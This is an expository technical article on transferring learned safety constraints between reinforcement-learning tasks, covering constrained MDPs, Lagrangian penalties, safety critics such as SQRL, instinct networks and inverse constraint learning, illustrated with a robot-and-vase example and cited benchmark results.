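# Transfer of learned safety constraints between tasks in reinforcement learning

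## Constraints, tasks and what can change between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, a number that the designer assigns to outcomes. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain situations, such as a fall or a collision. Transfer of learned safety constraints means taking what an agent has learned about those situations in one task and using it in another.

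Interest in transfer arises because an agent that learns by trial and error, starting with no knowledge, finds out that an action does harm by taking it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues wrote in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), "Learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states." Such visits do no damage in a simulator. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected simulators to prove too crude for problems involving people, so training would move into the real world. The announcement of their test environments, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), described the goal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

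An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot meet that goal. It can if it learns from accidents beforehand, in ways that cause little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a simulation, running a robot slowly, having a person stand by, or using records of past car crashes. But learning once is not enough. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) points out that an agent given a new task has to try random actions again, which can violate safety constraints, and that retraining may erase its ability to avoid hazards.

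### A robot, a room and a vase

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach a door, and a vase stands near the direct path. The state is everything relevant at one moment: the robot's position and speed, the vase's position, and whether the vase is whole. An action is a command to the motors. The dynamics determine, usually with some randomness, which state follows a given state and action. The reward might be points for reaching the door, with fewer points the longer the crossing takes. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, normally a probability for each action in each state.

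So far, the robot's reward does not depend on the vase. The designer could subtract points for breaking it, but Ray and colleagues give two reasons against a fixed penalty. First, the designer cannot know before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not guarantee safety during training.

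The usual alternative keeps the two matters apart. Next to the reward $r$ stands a cost function $c$, a separate signal that marks unsafe states or actions. (Safety Gym in fact has objects named vases, small blocks that stand for fragile things, with a cost for touching or moving them.) The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999, then states the problem as

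$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs of that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The constraint requires the expected total cost to stay within the limit $d$. A task may have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

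Often the only signal available is a yes-or-no one. Srinivasan and colleagues assume only an indicator that reports whether the robot has fallen or dropped the object, because failure is easy to recognise but much harder to describe in advance. The states where the indicator is on form the failure set, which in the vase example is every state with a broken vase. A state where the vase is toppling but still whole is outside this set. If the vase can no longer be saved, that state belongs to the backward reachable tube, the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

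### Soft and hard limits

A soft constraint has a limit above zero, while a hard constraint has a limit of zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give battery use as an example of a soft constraint, since a robot can use some charge as long as it finishes before the battery is empty. They argue that collisions between robots and people need a hard constraint because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and they criticize most research for assuming a positive limit. Researchers typically run Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this permits an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode (one run of the task).

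Ninety-nine clean runs and one terrible one can meet the same average limit as a hundred mediocre runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways of writing the requirement, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a limit that holds at every step with probability 1. It also uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected number also bounds the probability. For something that can happen only once, like breaking the vase, the two are equal if one leaves out discounting.

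### The price of a broken vase

Suppose the straight path earns 10 points and breaks the vase on one crossing in five, while a detour earns 8 and never breaks it. A broken vase has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The best permitted policy takes the straight path half the time and the detour otherwise, which gives an expected reward of 9 points and an expected cost of 0.1. This illustrates Altman's result, reported in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025), that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Under a hard limit, only the detour is permitted, and the best reward is 8.

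Most algorithms look for such a policy by putting a price on cost. This is the Lagrangian form,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. In the example the straight path is worth $10-0.2\lambda$ and the detour 8 (the term $\lambda d$ is the same for both), so the robot changes its route when the price passes 10. The algorithm does not know that figure in advance. It adjusts the price as it goes,

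$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with a step size $\alpha$: up when the policy exceeds the limit, down when there is slack.

If the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 1, each update adds 0.1, so the multiplier takes a hundred updates to reach 10. Until then, the robot goes straight and breaks one vase in every five crossings. After that, the multiplier hovers around 10 and the robot switches back and forth between routes. With a hard limit, $J_c(\pi)-0$ is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues find that Lagrangian methods under hard constraints tend to end up either unsafe or so cautious that they barely do the task, depending on the size of the penalty.

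### What can differ between two tasks

From here on, a task means a reward to be maximised in an environment, together with any safety requirement that applies there. The agent learns something about safety in the source task and uses it in a new one, the target task. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) models the general case as a CMDP whose dynamics, reward, cost function and cost limit may all change between tasks. The states and actions stay the same in this model, but in practice the agent's surroundings and what it can observe of them also change.

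A change of reward is formally the mildest case. The robot must now go to the window, but the vase, the floor and the motors are as before. Ray and colleagues had this case in mind when they conjectured that constraints would transfer better than rewards, because a reward for assembling one product may be little help in assembling another, while "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building. But a new reward also sends the agent to new places. If the robot never went near the window in the source task, it has no experience of what can break there.

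A change of dynamics leaves the requirement the same but can change which behavior meets it. The robot must still leave the vase whole, but on a polished floor it needs longer to stop, so an approach that used to be safe now hits the vase. Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction under the feet of a simulated four-legged robot. Coursey and colleagues removed a leg from a simulated running robot and then put it back, with a change every million steps.

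The robot's surroundings or sensors can change while the physics stays the same. The next room may have two vases, or a glass lamp of a kind the robot has never seen, or the robot may have a camera instead of a distance sensor. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the easiest version of one navigation task has 12 hazards that the robot can pass through, and the hardest adds 8 solid obstacles. The same agents earned less reward from camera images than from direct measurements and had more difficulty staying within the cost limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images.

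Finally, the safety requirement may change. In one CRAX task, a six-legged robot must walk with two particular feet off the ground, and at higher levels with three or four. What it learned at the first level is still true at the third, but incomplete. If the new requirement is looser instead, what the robot learned before makes it more careful than necessary. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the limit in the source task is no higher than in the target task. Under that assumption, an error in the limit can reduce reward but not safety.

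Real transfers usually combine these changes. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), for instance, moved agents from a button-pressing task to a navigation task, which changed both the reward and the location of the costly states.

### What an agent can take along

The most direct thing to transfer is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely each state and action is to lead to failure later. For the robot, it would give a high estimate when the robot is half a metre from the vase and moving fast towards it. The estimate depends on the dynamics and on how the robot behaves afterwards, so it can be wrong when either changes.

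A constraint is more abstract. "Do not touch the vase" does not specify a speed or stopping distance, so it still applies on a polished floor, but the robot has to work out again which movements satisfy it. The constraint is also distinct from the multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it. If the detour in the next room earned only 4 points, it would take a penalty of 30 to make the robot give up the straight path, and a robot that kept its old penalty of 10 would go straight. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore re-estimate the multiplier for the target task in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*.

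An agent can also keep a policy or part of one (a skill), such as a way of walking without falling. Or it can keep only network weights as a starting point, so that it learns the new task faster. These weights may contain nothing about safety, in which case they may do harm. Tomilin and colleagues took policies trained without regard to cost and continued training them with safe algorithms. On a robot-arm task, all but one algorithm exceeded the cost limit after the transfer. On a walking task with hazards in the path, the same procedure helped because agents trained with the safe algorithms from the start had become too cautious.

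### Measuring success

Three quantities matter: failures during learning, failures after learning, and reward lost to caution. Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the first by the cost rate, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that averaging over a long run can hide a bad start. If each failure in the target task is serious, the number of failures is more informative. Tomilin and colleagues measure only the cost above the limit, as a fraction of the limit. This suits soft constraints but is undefined when the limit is zero.

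Ray and colleagues' results on 18 Safety Gym environments show how far the three can diverge. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. Their Lagrangian versions add an adjustable penalty for cost, and CPO is a form of TRPO that recalculates its penalty at every update. All figures are relative to plain PPO.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
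|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The Lagrangian methods ended training slightly above the limit and lost two thirds or more of the reward. Their rate of unsafe events during training was about a quarter of PPO's. The table doesn't show how much of the lost reward was avoidable. Some of the loss is necessary for safety, like the 2 points the robot loses by taking the detour. A robot that refuses to move also loses the other 8 points, through needless caution. Measuring the avoidable loss requires a comparison with the best safe policy, which is unknown in most benchmarks.

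To evaluate transfer, Yang and colleagues compare an agent that has source knowledge with one that learns from scratch. They measure how much closer to the safety limit the first agent starts (the safety jump-start) and how much sooner it becomes safe. If both agents are safe throughout, they make the same two comparisons for reward. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, agents with frozen source knowledge met the constraint sooner than agents trained from scratch but performed worse in the end. Letting the knowledge adapt to the target task removed this disadvantage.

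An agent can end up with a safe policy without having learned it safely, and papers that report "safe" agents often mean only that the final policy is safe. Wagner and colleagues are concerned with the deployed policy and assume that training happens where violations do no harm. *TraCeS* (2025) acknowledges that it, like other Lagrangian methods, aims at eventual compliance. When Tomilin and colleagues tracked four algorithms on a task where a humanoid must keep below a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, and the fourth barely learned the task. A higher initial penalty does not necessarily help. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Lagrangian method violated its constraints significantly whether the penalty multiplier started at 0 or at 4.

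Methods that stay safe while learning tend to start with prior knowledge. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) is given a safe policy and returns to it whenever confidence in a better one is still too low. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with policies trained under the wrong dynamics and improves them under the true ones. It stayed within the safety limits throughout learning on all five simulated tasks tested. A source task can also supply prior knowledge, but if it matches the target task badly, that knowledge can mislead the agent, and the practice needed in the target task to correct the error carries its own risks. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem for cars changing lanes.

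## Safety critics trained on earlier tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues proposed safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL) in 2020 to transfer a safety critic from one task to another. Researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026. The agent first learns a policy and a safety critic in a source task where failures do little harm. It then learns the target task while the critic limits which actions it may take. The two tasks have the same states, actions and definition of failure, but their rewards, dynamics and starting states may differ.

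### From a failure signal to a risk score

SQRL's failure indicator $\mathcal I(s)$ is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere, so by itself it gives no warning. A classifier that predicted it one step ahead would give one step of warning. The safety critic gives earlier warning by passing the signal back from failed states to the actions that led there:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\mathcal I(s)+\big(1-\mathcal I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb E_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

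Here $s'$ is the next state under the source dynamics and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. A failed state scores 1. In any other state, the score is the average score one step later, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ below 1. Since an episode ends at the first failure, the score is a discounted probability of failing. A neural network learns it from recorded steps by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A slowly changing copy of the network computes the right-hand side.

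With a discount of 0.9, a movement that breaks the vase at once in 10% of cases, and is otherwise harmless, scores $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. A threshold of 0.05 blocks it and a threshold of 0.2 allows it. A movement after which the vase is certain to break 30 steps later scores $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04, so both thresholds allow it. The certain breakage scores lower than the 10% chance of immediate breakage because the score combines likelihood and delay.

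Srinivasan and colleagues used even lower discounts, 0.7 by default and 0.65 for navigation, with a default threshold of 0.1. At the default values, a failure that is certain to occur in seven steps scores 0.08 and passes, as does an immediate failure risk of up to 14%. The distant failure's score rises as it gets closer and exceeds the threshold at six steps, which is early enough if the robot can stop within six steps. On a more slippery floor it may need ten, and a discount chosen in the source task does not account for the longer stopping distance.

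Some later methods replace the discount with a fixed window. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps. A fall at the end of the window gets the same label as an immediate one, but less weight in training because it is less certain. In simulation, longer windows caught more delayed falls, but the critic became harder to train and could be too cautious when conditions changed. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also checks a limited number of future steps, using a learned model of the dynamics, and hands control to a recovery policy if the predicted cost is too high.

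### Blocking actions

During both phases of SQRL, the critic acts as a mask on the policy $\pi$:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the threshold. A motor command can take infinitely many values, so the program draws a number of candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest, favouring the ones the policy already preferred. If none is left, it takes the candidate with the lowest score. In the experiments these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot, at the price of most further reward in that episode.

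The mask also solves a problem with the training data. An action's score depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, and early in training the policy is close to random, so even careful actions often precede an accident. A critic trained on all the data from that period would rate careful actions as dangerous. But the critic also needs examples of failure, so it can't be trained on careful behaviour alone. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect its data with the masked policy and keep only recent episodes. Among the actions the mask allows, they pick those that score just under the threshold, because these teach the critic most about the border between safe and unsafe.

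Their program departs from this idea by drawing the next action $a'$ from the policy without the mask when it computes the right-hand side of the critic's equation. A new critic rejects almost every action, so with the mask it would never learn that some of them are safe. The score therefore partly describes an agent that is less careful than the real one, and it tends to be too high.

In the target task, the policy maximises (leaving out a term that encourages varied actions)

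$$\mathbb E\big[\,r_{\text{target}}(s,a)+\nu\,\big(\epsilon-Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ sets the penalty for proposing risky actions. The mask would block these actions anyway, but a policy that kept proposing them would depend on the mask at every step. The critic, the threshold and the discount stay fixed after pretraining. The designer has to tune the threshold and the discount in the source task because trying out values in the target task would be unsafe.

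### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent passes through in the target task keeps its discounted failure probability within the threshold. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

1. The critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
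2. An action leads directly into a given failed state either with probability zero or with a probability above the threshold.
3. The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that occur in the target task.
4. In every state that has not failed, some action has a chance of leading to another such state.

Two of these assumptions are doubtful even before the task changes. The assumption that every state has a safe action excludes states that are in the backward reachable tube but have not failed yet, such as that of the toppling vase. The assumption about probabilities is slightly too weak for the proof. With a threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7, an action with a 12% risk of immediate failure satisfies the assumption but scores only 0.084, so the mask allows it.

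A new task is most likely to break the assumption of coverage. If only the reward changes, the old scores remain accurate in states where the agent had enough data, provided it then behaves as carefully as before. But a robot that practised walking at 0.3 metres per second has little data on walking at 0.4. The network has to extrapolate to those states, and its training does not determine whether its scores there will be too high or too low.

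A safety critic transfers less well when the new task has different dynamics. Its scores are based on an average over next states in the source task, so they can be wrong even in states it saw during training. A safe action may also no longer be guaranteed. For example, a robot that could always brake on carpet may be unable to stop on a polished floor.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) used three robot-arm tasks to measure how much accuracy a critic loses outside its training data. They trained a critic with SQRL's objective and tested whether it could tell failed runs from safe ones, first in familiar conditions and then with changes such as new camera angles, shifted blocks or unfamiliar objects next to a USB socket. The goal and the definition of failure stayed the same. They scored the critic by balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of safe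 runs recognised, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and conditions | Failures caught | Safe runs recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a block, familiar | 77% | 93% | 0.85 |
| Pulling out a block, changed | 61% | 71% | 0.66 |
| Placing a nut on a peg, familiar | 23% | 81% | 0.52 |
| Placing a nut on a peg, changed | 38% | 59% | 0.49 |
| Inserting a USB plug, familiar | 58% | 81% | 0.70 |
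| Inserting a USB plug, changed | 51% | 65% | 0.58 |

False alarms became more common on all three tasks, and missed dangers became more common on two. On the nut task, the critic was barely better than guessing even in familiar conditions, perhaps because failures can happen while grasping, carrying or inserting. Coverage is therefore necessary but not enough to make a critic reliable. Shithil and Liu's own critic also estimates how little evidence supports a score. When they used this estimate to trigger a recovery policy, unsafe events during learning fell by 13% to 57% compared with the SQRL-style critic.

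### SQRL's three experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in simulation, on tasks where the target resembled the source. The most informative comparison is with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm on which they built SQRL. They trained SAC in the same two phases but without a safety critic, so differences between SAC and SQRL come from the critic.

In the navigation task, a simulated walker with random disturbances to its movements has to reach a goal, either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer path around them. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling about 1% of the time. The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent accepted. At 0.05 the agent took the longer path, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

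The second task used a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and now had to reach 0.4. The robot fell about 5% of the time while learning with SQRL, and about three times as often with SAC. It also learned faster and more steadily with SQRL, because a fall ends the episode and SAC's performance dropped sharply whenever it tried a policy that made the robot fall.

In the third task, a five-fingered hand with 24 joints had learned to turn a cube by 90 degrees and then had to turn it by 135 degrees. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method. SAC dropped it more often but earned more reward, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe SQRL's masked policy as overly cautious. The larger turn probably requires grips that were rare in pretraining, and a critic that rates them as unsafe prevents the agent from learning that some of them work.

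These results support transferring a critic to a harder version of the same task. Raising the walking speed by one third tests coverage only modestly, and none of the three target tasks contains a new kind of danger.

### Instinct networks

A mask can only reject actions. The network in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* also supplies a replacement. It receives the observation and the action that the policy proposes, and it outputs an action of its own and a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out the mixture

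$$a=m\,a_{\text{policy}}+(1-m)\,a_{\text{instinct}}.$$

The paper presents this as an advantage over SQRL, on the grounds that SQRL's masking suits discrete actions. But Srinivasan and colleagues had applied masking to continuous motor commands by sampling candidates. The more important difference is that the instinct network does not estimate an explicit probability of failure and has no threshold to adjust after training.

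Training the instinct takes two steps. First a policy learns to reach a goal in an area without hazards. The researchers then freeze this policy and add 24 hazards, so that it runs into them often and gives the instinct plenty of examples. On each step the instinct earns

$$15\,(1-100\,h)\,m\,r,$$

where $r$ is the progress towards the goal and $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. The factor $m$ makes it profitable to leave the policy in control while progress is safe. Entering a hazard multiplies the reward by −99, and a constant larger than 100 would make the instinct more conservative. (As written, the formula also gives a large positive reward for entering a hazard while moving away from the goal, since both factors are then negative.)

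In the target tasks, a new policy with random weights learned while protected by the finished instinct. One task was to press the right button among eight randomly placed hazards, and the other was to cross a field of 20 hazards and push a box to a goal. On the button task, the median run recorded 608 steps inside a hazard over about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or roughly one per hundred episodes. On both tasks, the protected agent had far fewer collisions than an agent that started from scratch or one that reused a policy from the source task. It earned slightly less reward on the button task, where it moved more slowly and hazards sometimes blocked its way, and about the same on the pushing task.

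The tasks differed in reward and in the arrangement of hazards, but a hazard always looked the same to the agent. The agent had distance sensors that detected only hazards, and their range was deliberately short. This simplifies transfer considerably, because the instinct can work without any other information about the task. A robot with a camera would first have to recognise that a glass lamp is in the same category as a vase.

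### Actions that are bad in every task

SQRL and instinct networks need a signal that marks failure, but the method in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) does not. It starts from several solved tasks that share states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward. Some actions, such as walking into a wall, are mistakes whatever the goal, so an action that is poor in all of the solved tasks is probably one to avoid in the next.

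For each solved task $i$, the agent already has a value $Q_i(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it can expect after an action. The method measures how far the action falls short of the best one available,

$$w_i(s,a)=\left|\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}{\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}\right|,$$

and selects actions for which the average of $w_i$ is high and similar across tasks. From the stored values it works back to the rewards that these actions must have earned, and uses them to train a separate value function, the prior. While the agent explores a new task, it rejects, with 95% probability, any exploratory action that the prior rates below the average of the available ones, and draws another.

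Karimpanal and colleagues also derive how much this helps. Suppose a state has $|A|$ actions of which $U$ are unsafe, the prior recognises a fraction $C$ of the unsafe ones, and the agent consults it with probability $\rho$. The number of unsafe exploratory actions is then the number without a prior multiplied by

$$1-\rho\,\frac{|A|\,C-U}{|A|-U}.$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and $\rho=0.95$, a perfect prior leaves 5% of the unsafe actions, while a prior that misses one unsafe action in five leaves 30%. The formula does not include false alarms, which the paper treats as only slowing down learning.

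The prior reduced collisions in a grid of corridors, on an island surrounded by water and in a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards. PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to a cost function, was much safer still on the Safety Gym task but learned it poorly. The researchers then changed the corridors. Starting from the old prior gave a lower initial prediction error than learning a new one on three maps with obstacles added or removed, but a slightly higher error on a fourth, where most obstacles had moved two cells up and to the right. They conclude that the prior transfers to some extent but not in general. This experiment measured prediction error, so it doesn't show how many collisions the old prior would have prevented or caused.

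The approach also depends on what the solved tasks rewarded and penalized. If none of their rewards accounted for the vase, breaking it is not a bad action in any of them, so the prior will not contain it. The prior may, however, contain a detour that is safe but wastes time in every known task.

### Counting steps to the nearest cost

With a discount of 0.9, a safety critic gives about the same score, 0.09, to a 10% chance of failure now and a certain failure 23 steps later. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* gives these cases very different outputs by predicting the delay itself. Its network takes a state and outputs the probability that the agent will next incur a cost in each four-step interval, up to a horizon of 40 or 80 steps. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps that actually remained until the next cost.

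This network's output is added to the policy's observations rather than used to block actions, and an ordinary safe algorithm such as CPO learns how to use it. The aim is to keep early penalties from making the agent avoid safe locations as well as risky ones. In a small island world, an agent penalised for falling into the water early in training came to rate every location as bad, and moved back and forth between a few cells near its start. An agent that also observed its distance from the water learned to tell risky locations from safe ones and reached the goal. In the Safety Gym navigation task, without any transfer, adding the network to CPO raised the final reward from about 6 to 11.6, while the cost per hundred steps fell only from 1.61 to 1.49.

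This network is trained on data from many recent policies, not only the current one, which matters for transfer. It describes how close states have been to danger under a mixture of behaviours, while SQRL describes the risk under one cautious policy. This should make the network depend less on any single task. In an ablation, training on the current policy alone helped less, and replacing the distribution with an expected likelihood of failure did not help at all, since CPO already estimates expected cost.

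In the transfer from button-pressing to navigation, agents that kept both their policy and the frozen network needed less data to learn than agents that kept only the policy. Updating the network in the target task reduced the data needed further and brought costs under the limit sooner. Agents with a frozen network had weaker final performance, which the paper attributes to costly states being distributed differently in the two tasks. The researchers had to change the sensors to make transfer possible, because Safety Gym normally has a separate set of readings for each type of object, which gave the two tasks inputs of different sizes. They merged the readings into one set that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

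A long delay before the unsafe outcome remains a problem for this method too. The paper gives the example of a single-track road that leads to an unsafe place. A vehicle at the start of the road is already committed to reaching it, but the network rates the vehicle's state as low risk because the danger is many steps away.

### Correcting a critic in the target task

A critic that fits the target task badly can be trained further on that task. *Recovery RL* (2020) pretrains a critic and a recovery policy on recorded data, switches to the recovery policy when the critic rejects an action, and continues to update both with every new step in the target task.

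When a safety critic trained on earlier tasks is used on a new task, its false alarms are harder to correct than the dangers it misses. An agent that takes a dangerous action the critic rated as safe has an accident, which provides data to correct the rating. If the critic wrongly rates an action as dangerous, the agent avoids it and never learns that it was safe. That error can be corrected only indirectly, when data about similar actions changes the network's estimate. Meta-learning trains a critic over many tasks so that it can be adjusted with little data. This reduces the number of accidents needed to correct the critic, but false alarms remain harder to correct than missed dangers.

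Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) observed persistent false alarms in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*. They pretrained agents on recorded data and continued training in the same environment, which is easier than moving to a new task. Their critics estimated expected total cost, not the probability of failure. On a task where a ball has to move in a circle, the pretrained agent stayed far below its cost limit for a long time, hardly improved its reward and did worse than an agent trained from scratch. Pretraining on recorded data deliberately assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, while most familiar ones have a cost of zero, so the agent had a strong incentive to keep to familiar actions.

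Chen and colleagues address this by retraining the pretrained policy's reward and cost critics before the agent acts. They keep the policy fixed and use the old records, without the extra cost for unfamiliar actions. Once new data arrive, a controller quickly adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. The agent earned much higher rewards within a few updates while respecting the limit. However, the new estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues welcome this because it encourages exploration. That is reasonable for a soft constraint, such as the limit of 20 on the ball task, but under a hard limit it could cause the accident that the critic was meant to prevent.

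Research on moving robots from simulation to reality indirectly supports updating the safety critic. *SLowRL* (2026) found that adapting only a legged robot's policy left a considerable loss in performance, and that the critic also needed adapting. That critic estimates reward, but a safety critic depends on the dynamics in the same way.

Continued training can also make a good critic worse. As the policy improves, failures become rare, and a critic that trains mostly on recent safe steps may lose its ability to recognize failures. Ju and colleagues guard against this by storing unsafe examples separately and drawing a fixed share of every training batch from them. Shithil and Liu avoid the problem by leaving their critic unchanged after pretraining. They set its thresholds once, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, so someone must collect 50 failures for each new task before learning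 begins.

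## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A safety critic needs failures to learn from, but careful behaviour can supply some of the same information without any failure. If a person hurrying across a room walks around the same spot every time, there is probably something there to avoid. Inverse constraint learning algorithms use this reasoning to estimate the constraint an expert obeyed, given the expert's demonstrations and the reward the expert was pursuing. A new agent can then combine that constraint with a different reward.

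### Evidence from a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the inference a probabilistic form. They assume an expert who prefers higher rewards but does not always pick the best path. A constraint $C$ removes some paths, and the probability of each remaining path $\xi$ depends on its total reward $R(\xi)$:

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'\text{ allowed by }C}e^{R(\xi')}}.$$

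The algorithm searches for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. The constraint must allow every demonstrated path and should rule out the paths that an unconstrained expert would probably have taken instead.

In the vase example, the straight path earns 10 points and the detour 8. Suppose a third, longer path by the far wall earns 3. An expert with no constraint would take the detour about 12% of the time, so the probability of five detours in a row would be about 1 in 42,000. If the straight path is off limits, the probability of five detours rises to 97%. Five such demonstrations are therefore strong evidence that the straight path is off limits. They are almost no evidence about whether the longest path is allowed, because an expert would rarely take it even if it were.

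But the probability of the demonstrations rises further, to 100%, if the long way round is forbidden too. Scobee and Sastry note that a learner free to forbid any set of states and actions will always forbid everything missing from the demonstrations. They instead add constraints one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature of the environment. At each step, the algorithm picks the constraint that rules out the behaviour with the highest total probability. It stops when the next constraint would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a threshold. With a sensible threshold, it would forbid the straight path and leave the long way round open.

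On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so nobody would have made that move. The omission does no harm in this task, but it would matter to an agent whose goal was to the left. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. After learning a reward from walks through the empty space, the method located the obstacle but also wrongly flagged three free spots.

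### From a grid to robots

This method needs a finite list of states and a model of the dynamics. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that outputs a value near 1 for an allowed state and action and near 0 for a forbidden one. Training alternates between two steps. First a policy learns to maximise the reward under the current constraint. Then the program raises the network's output on the expert's states and actions and lowers it on the policy's. These changes cancel out where the policy and the expert behave alike, and the output falls where only the policy goes. An extra term favours values near 1 to keep the number of constraints small.

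The researchers tested transfer with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from its starting point. Walking backwards is easier for it than walking forwards, so they barred it from going more than 3 units behind the start. After inferring this constraint from an expert's demonstrations, they applied it to two other agents, a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance.

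Two simpler methods did not transfer. One trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of an unconstrained agent. The other adapted GAIL, an imitation method, and had done as well as the full method on the original Ant. With the new agents, the constraints from both methods prevented all violations, but the agents earned less than one trained without a constraint, even though that agent's episodes ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both methods had forbidden too much. Good performance in the source task is therefore weak evidence that a constraint is correct, since a constraint that forbids everything off the expert's route can perform equally well there.

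The conditions favoured transfer. The boundary was a straight line in the same place for every agent. The point robot has a different body from the Ant, so the researchers retrained the constraint for it using only the Ant's position. This gave the learner much of what it would otherwise have had to find out, which was that the constraint depended on position.

### Why one task is not enough

Favouring small constraints reduces false alarms, but it cannot supply information that the demonstrations lack. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that demonstrations cannot show which of two constraints is right if they differ only in states that the expert never visits. For example, an expert who always walks to the door would behave the same whether the corner by the window was empty or full of glass.

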